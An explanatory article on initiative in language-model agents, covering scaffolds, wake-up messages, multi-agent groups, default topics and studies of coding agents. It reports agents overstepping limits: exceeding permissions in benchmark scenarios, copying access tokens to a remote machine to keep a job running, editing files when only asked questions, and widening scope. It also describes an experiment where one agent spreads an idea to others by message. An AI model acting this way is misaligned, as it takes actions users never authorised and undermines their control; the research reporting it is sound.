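# Initiative in multi-agent language-model systems: when agents propose their own topics

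## What counts as initiative in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model (a neural network trained to continue text), carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and passes the results back to the model. Most people use such agents as assistants that do one job for one person, but developers and researchers have also begun to place several agents in a shared chat or project and leave them running with a loose brief. Agents in these groups often come up with subjects and projects that nobody mentioned, and observers tend to describe this behaviour as initiative or as spontaneous. Both descriptions imply something about what caused the behaviour, but observers cannot determine the cause from the behaviour alone.

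The AI Village is a group of language-model agents run by AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities. Each agent has memory files and a virtual computer, and the agents talk in a group chat (Kozobarich, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*). The Village began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day. On 6 October 2025 an organiser told the agents they would get no goal that week and encouraged each to choose its own. The results ranged from generative art to news digests, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025).

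A coding assistant, by contrast, is expected to do the task it is given. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally waits for a request. Given a bug to fix, it gathers context, takes action and verifies the result, the three phases described in Anthropic's *how claude code works*. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the work back. A person's prompt starts the turn, and the turn ends when the model judges the task complete or needs more information.

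### Agent, scaffold, context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. The program around the model, called the scaffold, controls when the model runs and what text it receives, and executes its tool calls. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format, and calls the loop itself the "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, and "scaffold" covers both here. The same guide notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. An observer who credits Claude with starting a project may therefore be describing a property of the scaffold.

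The context is all the text the model receives in one call: instructions, any role description, notes, earlier messages, and tool results. The model carries nothing else over from previous calls. An agent's notes are stored in files outside the context until the scaffold or a tool loads them. When a conversation grows too long, some scaffolds replace it with a summary, and any detail the summary omits then has no effect unless the agent looks it up. The agent's history is the part of the context that built up during earlier work or conversation.

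Some scaffolds also send wake-up messages, which give an agent a turn when no person is present. OpenClaw, an agent program that people connect to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, sends one every 30 minutes by default, in place of a user's message. Under the default wording in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the agent must follow a checklist file if one exists, must not infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and must reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. By default, the scaffold hides that reply from the user. If the checklist file is missing, the agent still gets a turn and the model decides what to do. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents a similar mechanism for the Hermes agent, with an added instruction to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed. Its developers evidently expected that an agent might otherwise fill a free turn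 with busywork.

Wake-up messages show the difference between autonomy and proactivity, which everyday talk about "autonomous" agents tends to blur. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) use autonomy to mean acting without supervision and proactivity to mean deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. An agent that works alone for six hours on an assigned bug is highly autonomous but need not be proactive. A program that points out a failing test unasked, but needs permission to touch any file, is proactive with little autonomy. Bui and Evangelopoulos sort coding agents into three levels of proactivity and count staying silent as an action, alongside notifying, asking and drafting. The number of unrequested proposals an agent makes means little unless one also knows how many times it could have made one and held back.

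### Initiation and selection

Initiative involves two separate decisions. Initiation is making a proposal when nobody asked for one and the agent could have done nothing. Selection is choosing which topic to propose once a proposal is called for.

The question "what should we look at next?" leaves the topic open but calls for a proposal. An agent that answers with a subject of its own has selected a topic, but if it had stayed silent, it would have failed to answer. The same is true of the AI Village's message of October 2025. The coding assistant with a bug to fix doesn't choose a topic, because the request supplies one. If it fixes the bug and then mentions a security hole in the login page next to it, it has initiated something, in a small way. The contrast between the inventive group and the obedient assistant is therefore between a case that requires selection and one that leaves little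 room for it, and we can learn little about initiation from either.

A model runs only when a scaffold calls it, so initiative cannot mean starting from nothing. The usable test is whether the agent had a real option to do nothing on that turn. OpenClaw's wake-up message gives the agent that option. The prompt in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) does not, or not clearly. Szeider ran single agents with a memory, no task and no other agents to talk to, and describes the resulting patterns as spontaneous. But the prompt told the agent both that it could do what it wanted and that it "must proactively choose what to explore", so the agent could choose any subject but had to choose one.

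Earlier research on human dialogue drew a related distinction. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, tracked a single kind of control as it passed between speakers. Chu-Carroll and Brown, in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, separated dialogue initiative, which is the lead in the conversation, from task initiative, which is the lead in deciding what the participants should do. In their example, a student who wants to take a course asks who teaches it. An adviser who replies only that the student lacks the prerequisite takes the dialogue initiative, and one who also recommends a different course takes the task initiative as well. In the human planning dialogues they annotated, different speakers held the two initiatives in about a quarter of the turns, although their annotators agreed only moderately on who held the task initiative (a kappa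 of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). They list "Any suggestions?" as an explicit cue that a speaker is giving both initiatives to the hearer. A person who asks a group of agents an open question likewise gives them the lead before they respond.

### What can influence a model call

The analysis of all these cases rests on one fact about how language models work. Each call samples its output from a probability distribution:

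p(output | model weights, context, sampling settings)

The weights are the numbers set during training. The sampling settings control how the software picks each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the model's probabilities; temperature, for example, affects how often it picks less likely tokens. The model generates one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. If the output opens by naming a topic, any reasons that follow are a continuation of text that already contains the topic, so a persuasive justification is weak evidence of how the topic arose.

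Because sampling involves chance, identical calls can produce different topics. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the output of commercially served models varies even at temperature 0, where it should in theory be fixed. A single run in which an agent picks an odd topic is therefore weak evidence of what the agent tends to pick.

Other agents do not appear in the expression. They can influence a call only by adding text to its context, affecting when it happens, or changing tools and files. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind Viruses* how strongly text can influence an agent. They ran teams of six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one agent to spread an idea, at first only by direct message. In one team the idea was concern for whales, and agents that had started out writing code took up a whale-acoustics project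 and recorded it in their memory files. Across the study, a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The result shows that the text in an agent's context can change what it works on, but it is not evidence that groups generate topics unprompted, because the experimenters planted the idea.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) formalizes this point. Suppose every agent in a group runs on the same model and differs from the others only in its instructions and tools. A single program can play all the agents in turn by giving the model, at each step, the instructions, visible context and decoding settings that the agent would have had. The two setups produce the same distribution of transcripts if the tools behave deterministically, the order of turns depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and both setups share the same randomness (or use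 none). This is because both setups query the same conditional distribution at every step, so the equality carries over from one step to the next. In a group with one underlying model, the number of agents can therefore make a difference only through context, timing or files.

Groups still matter, because twenty agents writing to one another fill their contexts with material that a lone agent might never produce. The equivalence holds only if the program reproduces what each agent could and could not see, so putting every agent's private notes into one long conversation would break it. It also does not cover groups that mix models with different weights, such as the AI Village, which uses models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A mixed group could produce a wider range of topics than a uniform one even if no agent read another's messages.

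### What changes between the two settings

Between a coding assistant and a group with an open question, at least six things usually change together.

| | Coding assistant with a bug to fix | Group with an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Names the task | Asks for a topic |
| Who triggers the turn | A person, with each request | The scaffold, often for hours after one opening message |
| Memory | Mostly the current session and the project's files | Notes and messages from days or weeks of earlier activity |
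| Role text | Describes a coding assistant | May give each agent a name, a speciality or nothing |
| Product instructions and training | Favour completing the requested change | Often leave the work open, sometimes with the same models |
| Number of agents | Usually one | Several, sometimes with different weights |

Comparing the two columns cannot show which row accounts for a difference in the agents' behaviour. The opening question also varies between weeks that all count as free choice. When the AI Village held another free week in December 2025, the opening message included an instruction not to carry on with previous goals and a suggestion that the agents clear their inboxes on the side (AI Digest, 2025). The message for 16 February 2026 mentioned the park clean-ups that the agents had just organised and the coming retirement of one of the agents (AI Digest, 2026).

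*IdeaTaste* (2026) keeps the agent implementation constant and has it write research proposals under four conditions: with no topic, with an assigned topic, with an overview of current work in the field, and with an assigned topic plus access to other agents' proposals. Comparing the two assigned-topic conditions nearly isolates the effect of access to other agents' proposals, but agents with access also get two extra actions for searching them.

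### History, role and default topics

Three explanations remain for where an unnamed topic comes from, and they predict different things.

History is the most ordinary of these sources. An agent that has spent days struggling with a website has notes about those problems when it is asked for a new topic. At the start of an earlier free week in the Village, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro announced that it would document all the "platform instabilities" the agents had run into, according to a summary in AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*. A language model wrote the summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. AI Digest thinks most of the supposed bugs were the agents' own mistakes, but an agent can get a project from a mistaken note as well as from a correct one. If history is the source, giving the same model a different history, with everything else fixed, should change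 its topics to match. A lone agent that reads the group's log should also propose much the same topics as the group's members.

A role is a stable difference between agents in what they do. Designers can write it into the instructions ("you are the critic"), or it can develop as agents interact. Two agents with the same model and history but different written roles should propose different topics, and swapping their role texts should swap the topics. Developed roles are harder to identify because they exist only in notes and messages, which are part of the agents' history. Persistence across projects would distinguish them from the rest of that history. For example, an agent that audits other agents' work on one project should also do so on the next, when the subject matter is new.

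The group may also contribute very little to the choice of topic. Default topics are the ones a given model tends to produce when its context specifies none, and a fluent model can add enough local detail to make a default read like a considered response to the situation. If the topics are defaults, they should recur in fresh copies of the model with no history and no role, and change when someone swaps the model. Szeider's runs offer some support for this. OpenAI's o3 set about building projects in all three of its runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned to the nature of its own existence in all three. But there were only three runs per model, and the context was not blank, since the prompt told each agent that it was autonomous and existed "in cycles".

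The explanations can all be true of a single proposal. An agent might bring up a broken website because of its history, respond with a report because it is the group's record-keeper, and turn the report into a ten-part guide because of the model's defaults. The explanations also influence one another over time. If an agent writes a default topic into its memory on Monday, the topic is part of its history by Tuesday, and it may be part of its role by Friday if the other agents come to expect that agent to handle it. An experimenter who then wipes the memory and sees the topic vanish could conclude that history produced it, even though it entered the memory as a default.

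## Coding assistants: why they wait to be asked

A coding assistant may start nothing new because its scaffold gives it no turn in which to act, or because it has a turn but keeps to the request. Whether it keeps to the request depends on the model's training and the instructions in its context.

### One request from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python coding tasks, includes a request to change astropy, a library for astronomers. The request is for a new option, `header_rows`, in the code that writes tables in a text format called RST. A coding agent would typically go through four steps:

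1. The scaffold puts its default instructions, the tool descriptions, the project's instruction file (if there is one) and the request into the context, and calls the model.
2. The model outputs a tool call, such as a search for the table-writing code. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.
3. The model outputs an edit and then a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the error message enters the context and the model usually outputs another edit.
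4. The model outputs a summary with no tool call in it. The scaffold shows the summary to the user and stops calling the model.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a single attempt at this task. It produced a 24-line patch (the changes an agent submits) that passed the benchmark's hidden tests and stayed within the request.

After step 4, the agent cannot come up with another idea because no computation takes place until the next request. A model with a strong tendency to start projects would be just as inactive at this point as a model with none, so inactivity between requests is evidence only about the scaffold.

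On any call during the session, the model could edit an unrelated file or mention a different bug. It also has some control over when the session ends, since the loop continues for as long as its output contains tool calls. A model that kept finding more to do could go on until it reached a limit on time or cost.

### What keeps an agent to the request

Training probably favours keeping to the request. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers adjust the model's weights according to a result that a program can check, such as whether the code passes its tests (Tang, Chen and colleagues, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026). An agent trained this way would earn nothing extra for starting a second project, and it could lose the reward if the extra edits broke a test.

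Evaluations also usually have the user set the task. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares three ways of delegating a task: the user states all the requirements at once, adds them one by one, or adds them one by one and also reports faults. In all three, the user supplies every requirement. Bui and Evangelopoulos criticize agent benchmarks in general for assuming that a developer has already formulated the task.

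None of this measures how training affects initiative, and training on long tasks may increase it. Moonshot AI reported "excessive proactiveness" in its Kimi K3 model and suspected training on long tasks as the cause, according to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026). An agent that has to finish a long job alone must settle some ambiguities without asking, and rewarding it for finishing may strengthen that habit.

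Instructions are the other restraint. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where a coding agent can find them: the platform's default instructions, which users usually cannot edit; the product developer's system prompt; tool descriptions; descriptions of reusable skills; project files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md; and the user's request. A rule such as "change only what the issue requires" could appear in several of them. Vendors regard some unrequested work as a fault. Lim and Neo report that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a case in which a user asked the model to keep a job running, and the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it.

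Coding assistants do not reliably keep their changes small when asked to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reviews earlier work in which instructions to preserve existing code reduced unnecessary edits to single functions, but instructions to keep changes minimal barely helped when agents worked on whole projects.

Harness-IF is a broader test of rule-following. Huang and colleagues collected 642 rules, starting from the instruction files and contributor guides of public software projects, and built 60 multi-turn coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. Twelve models attempted each task three times. The researchers scored each rule separately, and only in runs where it applied, which covered 256 rules. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the applicable rules. They broke rules that forbade an action or capped a quantity in 20.8% of cases,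 close to the 23.8% for rules that required something.

An agent may also follow a rule because it would have done the same thing anyway. To find such cases, Huang and colleagues re-ran tasks without the rules and observed what nine model versions did by default. Where that evidence was missing, they relied on existing labels. All twelve models scored lower on rules that opposed the default than they did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The exact scores are uncertain, because a language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts and a different judge model agreed with it on only 62.1% of a small sample. The gap was larger when the researchers counted only verdicts that a program could check.

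Where a rule appears also affects how well models follow it. In a separate test with conflicting rules, nine older models followed rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message equally well on average, and followed all three better than rules in tool or skill descriptions. A maintainer who writes "keep changes minimal" in a project file may therefore restrain an agent about as much as a user who types it in a message.

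Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched 621 versions of project files in real use to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. One language model extracted the instructions from the files, and another wrote a script for each instruction to check whether commits complied with it. This left 2,053 instructions with a usable script and at least one commit to which they applied.

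On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Some of this split is an artefact, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, yet most instructions remained at one extreme or the other when Voria and colleagues required at least five relevant commits. A bigger problem is that, in a manual review, only 67 of 94 scripts used to check compliance correctly tested what the instruction required. A typical mistake was to treat an example in the file as a strict requirement, which understates compliance. Other scripts approved any commit in which they found nothing to check, which overstates it. The method also leaves out instructions such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for style errors), because the resulting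 files do not show whether the agent complied.

Neither study isolates the effect of rules about scope. An assistant told to stay within the request might have done so anyway, and removing the instruction would test this.

### Work that nobody asked for

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios in which a harmless request leaves room for an agent to go too far. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk, some project files and a backup with the only copy of the production passwords. Each prompt came in two versions that differed only in whether they included a section stating what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code exceeded its permission in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when that section was missing and in none when it was included.

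The scaffold also mattered during the turn. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, and higher in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. But asking first does not guarantee restraint. In *SNARE* (2026), which adapts its scenarios to draw out this behaviour, rates ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across combinations of product and model, and OpenHands running GLM-5 had the highest. Both benchmarks use scenarios designed to provoke overstepping, so their rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

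Lim and Neo cut 100 real Claude Code sessions partway through and had a language model take over as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. None of the questions requested a change, yet Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the simulated user asked why the agent had handled a failure in a particular way. Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism, edited three files and added a change the user had never mentioned.

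The models seem to have read these questions as hints, which is often how people mean them. The counts also include trivial edits. A human reviewer checked ten of the verdicts and disagreed with three, each time because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Weighted to the full set of sessions, the reviewer's judgements imply that a person would count only about 55% of the flagged cases as edits. Lim and Neo kept the strict definition, under which any edit counts, so their figures are best read as upper limits on changes to working code.

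Developers complain when coding agents do work they didn't ask for. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 10.2% of these episodes the agent had gone beyond the stated scope on its own initiative, and in 38.3% it had broken an explicit constraint. One agent turned a small change, letting a database column hold empty values, into a full migration procedure. The percentages are shares of complaints, not of sessions, and they exclude extra work that developers welcomed or didn't notice.

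Some of the extra work is probably welcome. Goel and colleagues analysed 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but 61% of the extra edits added or changed tests and 13% were documentation. To find unneeded code, the researchers undid each block of changes in turn and counted it as unneeded if the task's tests still passed. On average, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded by this measure, and the share was slightly higher for the developers' own patches. A second check, which used the developers' patch as a reference, reversed that result, so the study doesn't establish that agents write less unneeded code than people. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, 58% of the extra edits were code.

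Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which they were exploring or reproducing the problem, so few were left over from debugging. The model apparently produces the extra code as part of its solution.

Single agents therefore do more than follow instructions. They add tests, respond to questions by making edits, and delete files that the user wanted to keep. But almost all of this work is closely related to the request. An agent that rewrites a database procedure without permission has taken initiative, but the user's request largely determined the topic. These studies also provide little evidence about proposals made in words. Goel, Lim, Qu and their colleagues counted edits and other actions, so an agent that finished its task and suggested an unrelated project would not appear in their figures.

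### Giving the assistant a turn of its own

Several products now start a coding agent without a new request. Cursor Automations, Claude Code Routines and Google's Jules Scheduled Tasks run agents on a schedule or in response to events, such as activity on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. A similar mechanism gives agents turns on Moltbook, a social network for agents. In the coding products, a person still sets up the schedule or event and usually writes the agent's instructions too, so the agent gets the turn it lacked after step 4, but usually with a topic already chosen.

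Bui and Evangelopoulos place such products in the middle of their three levels of proactivity. A *reactive* agent runs only when the developer starts an interaction. A *scheduled* agent runs at set times or after predefined events, and may sort or filter what it reports. A *situation-aware* agent would follow events across the project continuously, decide whether any of them justified an interruption, and adjust to the developer's reactions. At every point it would notify, ask, draft or stay silent, whichever had the highest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of interrupting:

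a* = argmax over a of { E[U(o; θ)] − Cost(s, a; θ) }

Here *a* is one of the four actions, *o* is its outcome, *U* is how useful that outcome is to the developer, and θ is what the agent has learned about that developer. The cost depends on *s*, the developer's current situation.

One of their scenarios illustrates the rule. A payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its service in two weeks. On the first day, the developer is handling an unrelated emergency, and nothing suggests that the project will need to change soon. A week later, the developer is editing the checkout code, and the automated tests have started printing warnings. The numbers below are invented and are in minutes of the developer's time. In this example, a useful warning saves 60 minutes, and the chance that a warning is useful is 10% on the first day and 80% a week later.

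| Action | First day: benefit − cost | A week later: benefit − cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 − 0 = **0** | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Notify | 6 − 15 = −9 | 48 − 10 = **38** |
| Ask a question | 3 − 15 = −12 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Draft the change | 7 − 25 = −18 | 55 − 30 = 25 |

The agent should stay silent on the first day and notify the developer a week later. If another emergency then added 40 minutes to the time lost to every interruption, the agent should stay silent again.

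Bui and Evangelopoulos derive the rule from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). They say Horvitz proposed that an interactive system should weigh the expected benefit of acting, the expected harm of interrupting, and the benefit of leaving the user in control. The formula has no separate term for control, so a designer who cares about it would have to include it in the value of each outcome, for example by giving silence a positive benefit.

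Bui and Evangelopoulos compared deployed systems using public documentation. They rate Cursor Background Agents as reactive, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Jules, Cursor Automations and Claude Code Routines as scheduled. All five can reach a developer who has not opened a separate tool. Bui and Evangelopoulos found no documentation that any of the five estimates how disruptive an interruption would be or treats silence as an explicit choice, and they found partial evidence of learning from a developer's responses only in Cursor Automations. Vendors may use methods they do not document. The only entry rated situation-aware, LangChain's Ambient Agents, is a reference design, not a deployed product. OpenClaw, which the comparison leaves out, gives an agent an explicit way to stay silent, the HEARTBEAT_OK reply, but its default instructions do not set out a calculation of how disruptive an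 interruption would be.

The paper reports no measurements of its own, but it cites evidence that developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. In another study it cites, with 65 participants, 90% preferred an assistant that took account of what they were doing, against 47% for a more persistent version. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, also treats timing as a central problem, because a badly timed suggestion can break concentration and reduce trust. Product designers therefore have a commercial reason to keep assistants quiet, regardless of what the underlying models would do if given more turns.

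Tests of proactive help are still at an early stage. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) describes existing coding assistants as fundamentally reactive and introduces ProCodeBench, a benchmark built from records of what developers did in their code editors. The agent has to infer what the developer needs before being asked. PARE-Bench, which Bui and Evangelopoulos discuss, tests proactive help on 143 tasks in everyday applications, and the best model succeeds on about 42% of them.

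Even a successful agent of this kind would have more freedom over when to speak than over what to speak about, because the developer's project and needs would supply the subject. Szeider's runs showed that a single agent can choose its own projects when it is given turns but no task, so a coding assistant's narrow range of topics need not reflect a limit of the model.

### Adding agents with fixed roles

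*Adversarial Review* allows a small check of whether having more agents is enough to produce new topics. If it is, a team of coding agents should stray from its task more than a single agent does. The paper's team has a main agent that writes the code, a reviewer that raises problems and a critic that challenges the reviewer. The team received the same astropy request that a single attempt had solved with a 24-line patch.

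During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the `read()` function separately. The critic did not dismiss the question as outside the request, and the main agent wrote code to handle it. The resulting 32-line patch added a `read()` function that nobody had asked for, removed an existing setting, and failed the hidden tests. *Adversarial Review* identifies this widening of scope as the team's main failure on SWE-bench Verified, although in other cases the exchange between reviewer and critic led the main agent to the real bug.

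The additional agents produced more work on the same topic. A simple explanation is that the reviewer was instructed to look for problems, and an agent with such instructions tends to find some. A single model prompted to review its own plan might have raised the same question. One case cannot show how often this happens, and this one is a weak test of whether groups invent topics because the request had already fixed the topic. A better test would give the same team an open question and compare its proposals with those of a single agent that had the same number of model calls.

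## A language model given no topic

A group of agents that proposes a project on prime numbers may have picked a topic that a single copy of the same model would have brought up anyway. To check, an experimenter can measure the model's default topics by running many fresh copies without giving them a topic and counting the topics they bring up. These counts serve as a baseline for the group's proposals.

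### Text that starts from almost nothing

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) prompted 16 models with a few words or a punctuation mark and let them continue for up to 4,096 tokens. They collected 16,000 texts per model at a temperature of 1.0. The models were all open, which ruled out hidden instructions from a vendor. They came from four families: GPT-OSS (from OpenAI), DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen.

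Kwon and Zou also removed the chat template, the fixed format that normally marks the instructions, the user's message and the start of the model's reply. Without it, a model continues whatever text it receives.

The 36 inputs came in six styles. Statements such as "I want to talk about something." and questions such as "Shall we explore something?" resemble what a user might type in a chat. A third style, such as "Let's think step by step.", could be either a user's instruction or the start of a model's answer. The other 18 inputs are openings from casual speech ("Actually,"), openings from research papers ("This study analyzes") and lone punctuation marks, none of which look like requests.

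With the chat template restored, the models often replied by briefly asking what the user wanted to think through. Kwon and Zou attribute this to post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They don't report how often it happened, but it suggests that a chat model given no topic tends to ask the user for one. The topics they counted came from a setting with no user.

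GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, labelled each text with a category, such as mathematics, and a subcategory, such as topology. Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% of texts that it failed to label. Because a model might overuse labels for the subjects it favours, they had a Claude model and a Gemini model relabel about an eighth of the texts. Each model's labels exactly matched GPT-OSS-120B's on 72% to 75% of these texts, and many disagreements were between neighbouring fields such as medicine and biology. Human checking was limited to a rough inspection of about 200 labels.

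The texts covered a wide range, with 123 categories that each contained at least 50 texts. The families nevertheless had clearly different defaults.

| Family | Models | Prominent content | Share on religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | Programming (27.1%), mathematics (24.6%) | Under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | Religious text; Fortran within programming | 4.6% | 56.4% |
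| Qwen | 7 | Multiple-choice exam questions | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama | 5 | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Programming and mathematics together made up 51.7% of GPT-OSS's texts, compared with 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. The GPT-OSS figure was above half with all three labelling models, so bias in the original labeller doesn't explain it. Programming and mathematics were both among the top five subjects for every family.

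Models from the same family usually had similar defaults. The two sizes of GPT-OSS scored 0.94 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical topic distributions. A classifier could identify which family had written a text 80.4% of the time, but the exact model only 49.6% of the time. This suggests that the defaults come from something models in a family share, such as training data. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions come from its training data, but they did not test this.

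The style of the input also affected the topic. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after casual openings, "Let's" sentences and punctuation, while the model wrote more about medicine and biology after openings from research papers. An input that names no subject can therefore still favour some subjects, presumably because texts that begin "This study analyzes" are more often about medicine than about algebra.

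Some texts became repetitive. Kwon and Zou counted a text as repetitive if it contained a phrase of at least ten characters at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. By this definition, 6.8% of all texts were repetitive, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Once a loop began, it almost always continued to the length limit. GPT-OSS mostly repeated formatting, such as the marks that open a block of code. Over a quarter of the repetitive texts from both Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite phrases such as "let me know", and one Llama text repeated working links to somebody's personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. Before labelling each text, the researchers cut it where the loop began, so the loops did not inflate the topic counts. An agent stuck on one phrase may also be in such a loop, so the repetition is weak evidence that it is interested in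 the subject.

### How training can produce a favourite subject

A base model, which has had no post-training, learns to predict text by many writers. If it is asked to name a food, it should spread its answers over many foods, because many continuations are plausible. Post-training rewards particular answers or trains the model on selected examples, which can concentrate its answers on a few topics.

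*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared a base model with its instruction-tuned (post-trained) version. Each of eight prompts named a category and let the model choose within it, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." The other categories were sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions. Each model produced 50 completions per prompt at a temperature of 1. In all eight categories, the tuned model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did and named fewer different topics.

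The tuned model also seems to settle on a topic before it writes anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer one of the open prompts and then judge whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the model had answered freely, they replaced its stored internal data for the prompt with data from a prompt about a specific topic, such as haggis. The model could then wrongly report that someone else had written its opening. The error occurred in all eight categories, although not with every timing of the replacement. The stored data apparently included an intended topic, which the model compared with its answer. If so, a model's reasons for finding haggis interesting come after the choice of haggis. The evidence comes mostly from one older model and simple prompts, and the researchers did not test agents that also read files and tool results.

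Training can turn a model's mild tendency towards a topic into a strong one. As an invented example, suppose a base model picks astronomy in 20% of runs and each of eight other topics in 10%, so the odds of astronomy are 1 to 4. If a round of training multiplies those odds by four, astronomy's share rises to 50%. A second such round raises it to 80%. Ten fresh copies of the trained model would mostly propose astronomy without exchanging a message, and an observer could easily mistake this for a shared interest that had developed in the group.

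OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar effect of training on word choice, in which the company's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own outputs reinforced the habit. Choosing a subject may work differently from choosing a metaphor, but the case shows that a reward meant for one role can affect a model's output when it has no role.

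Default topics may also affect what a model picks from a list. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, told 20 models that they had some free time and let them write about anything. The researchers then used a language model to write questions that would call for similar texts. When asked to choose one of two questions to answer, nearly every model chose the generated questions more often than any category of real questions from Quora. Style may explain some of this, since a language model had written the questions and the models also favoured well-written ones. Even so, an agent that chooses among other agents' proposals could favour the ones closest to its own defaults. Wang and colleagues also ran free sessions with tools, in which different models did different things.

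### Agreement between different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that mixing model families would widen a group's range of ideas, as it should if each family had its own defaults. The researchers asked more than 70 models 100 open questions taken from real chatbot use, repeating each question 50 times per model, and report detailed results for 25 of the models. They used a separate model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

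Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Repeated answers from a single model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or training data contaminated with model-written text as possible causes. They tested neither and leave open whether the similarity arises in the first stage of training or in post-training.

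Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the agreement. Two answers to the same question share a subject, a language and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. They compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some agreement remains after this correction, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

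Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found a river in 80.5% of the answers. A river also appeared in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original study's models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison by Wenger and Kenett (2025) that did include people and found the models' responses much more alike than people's.

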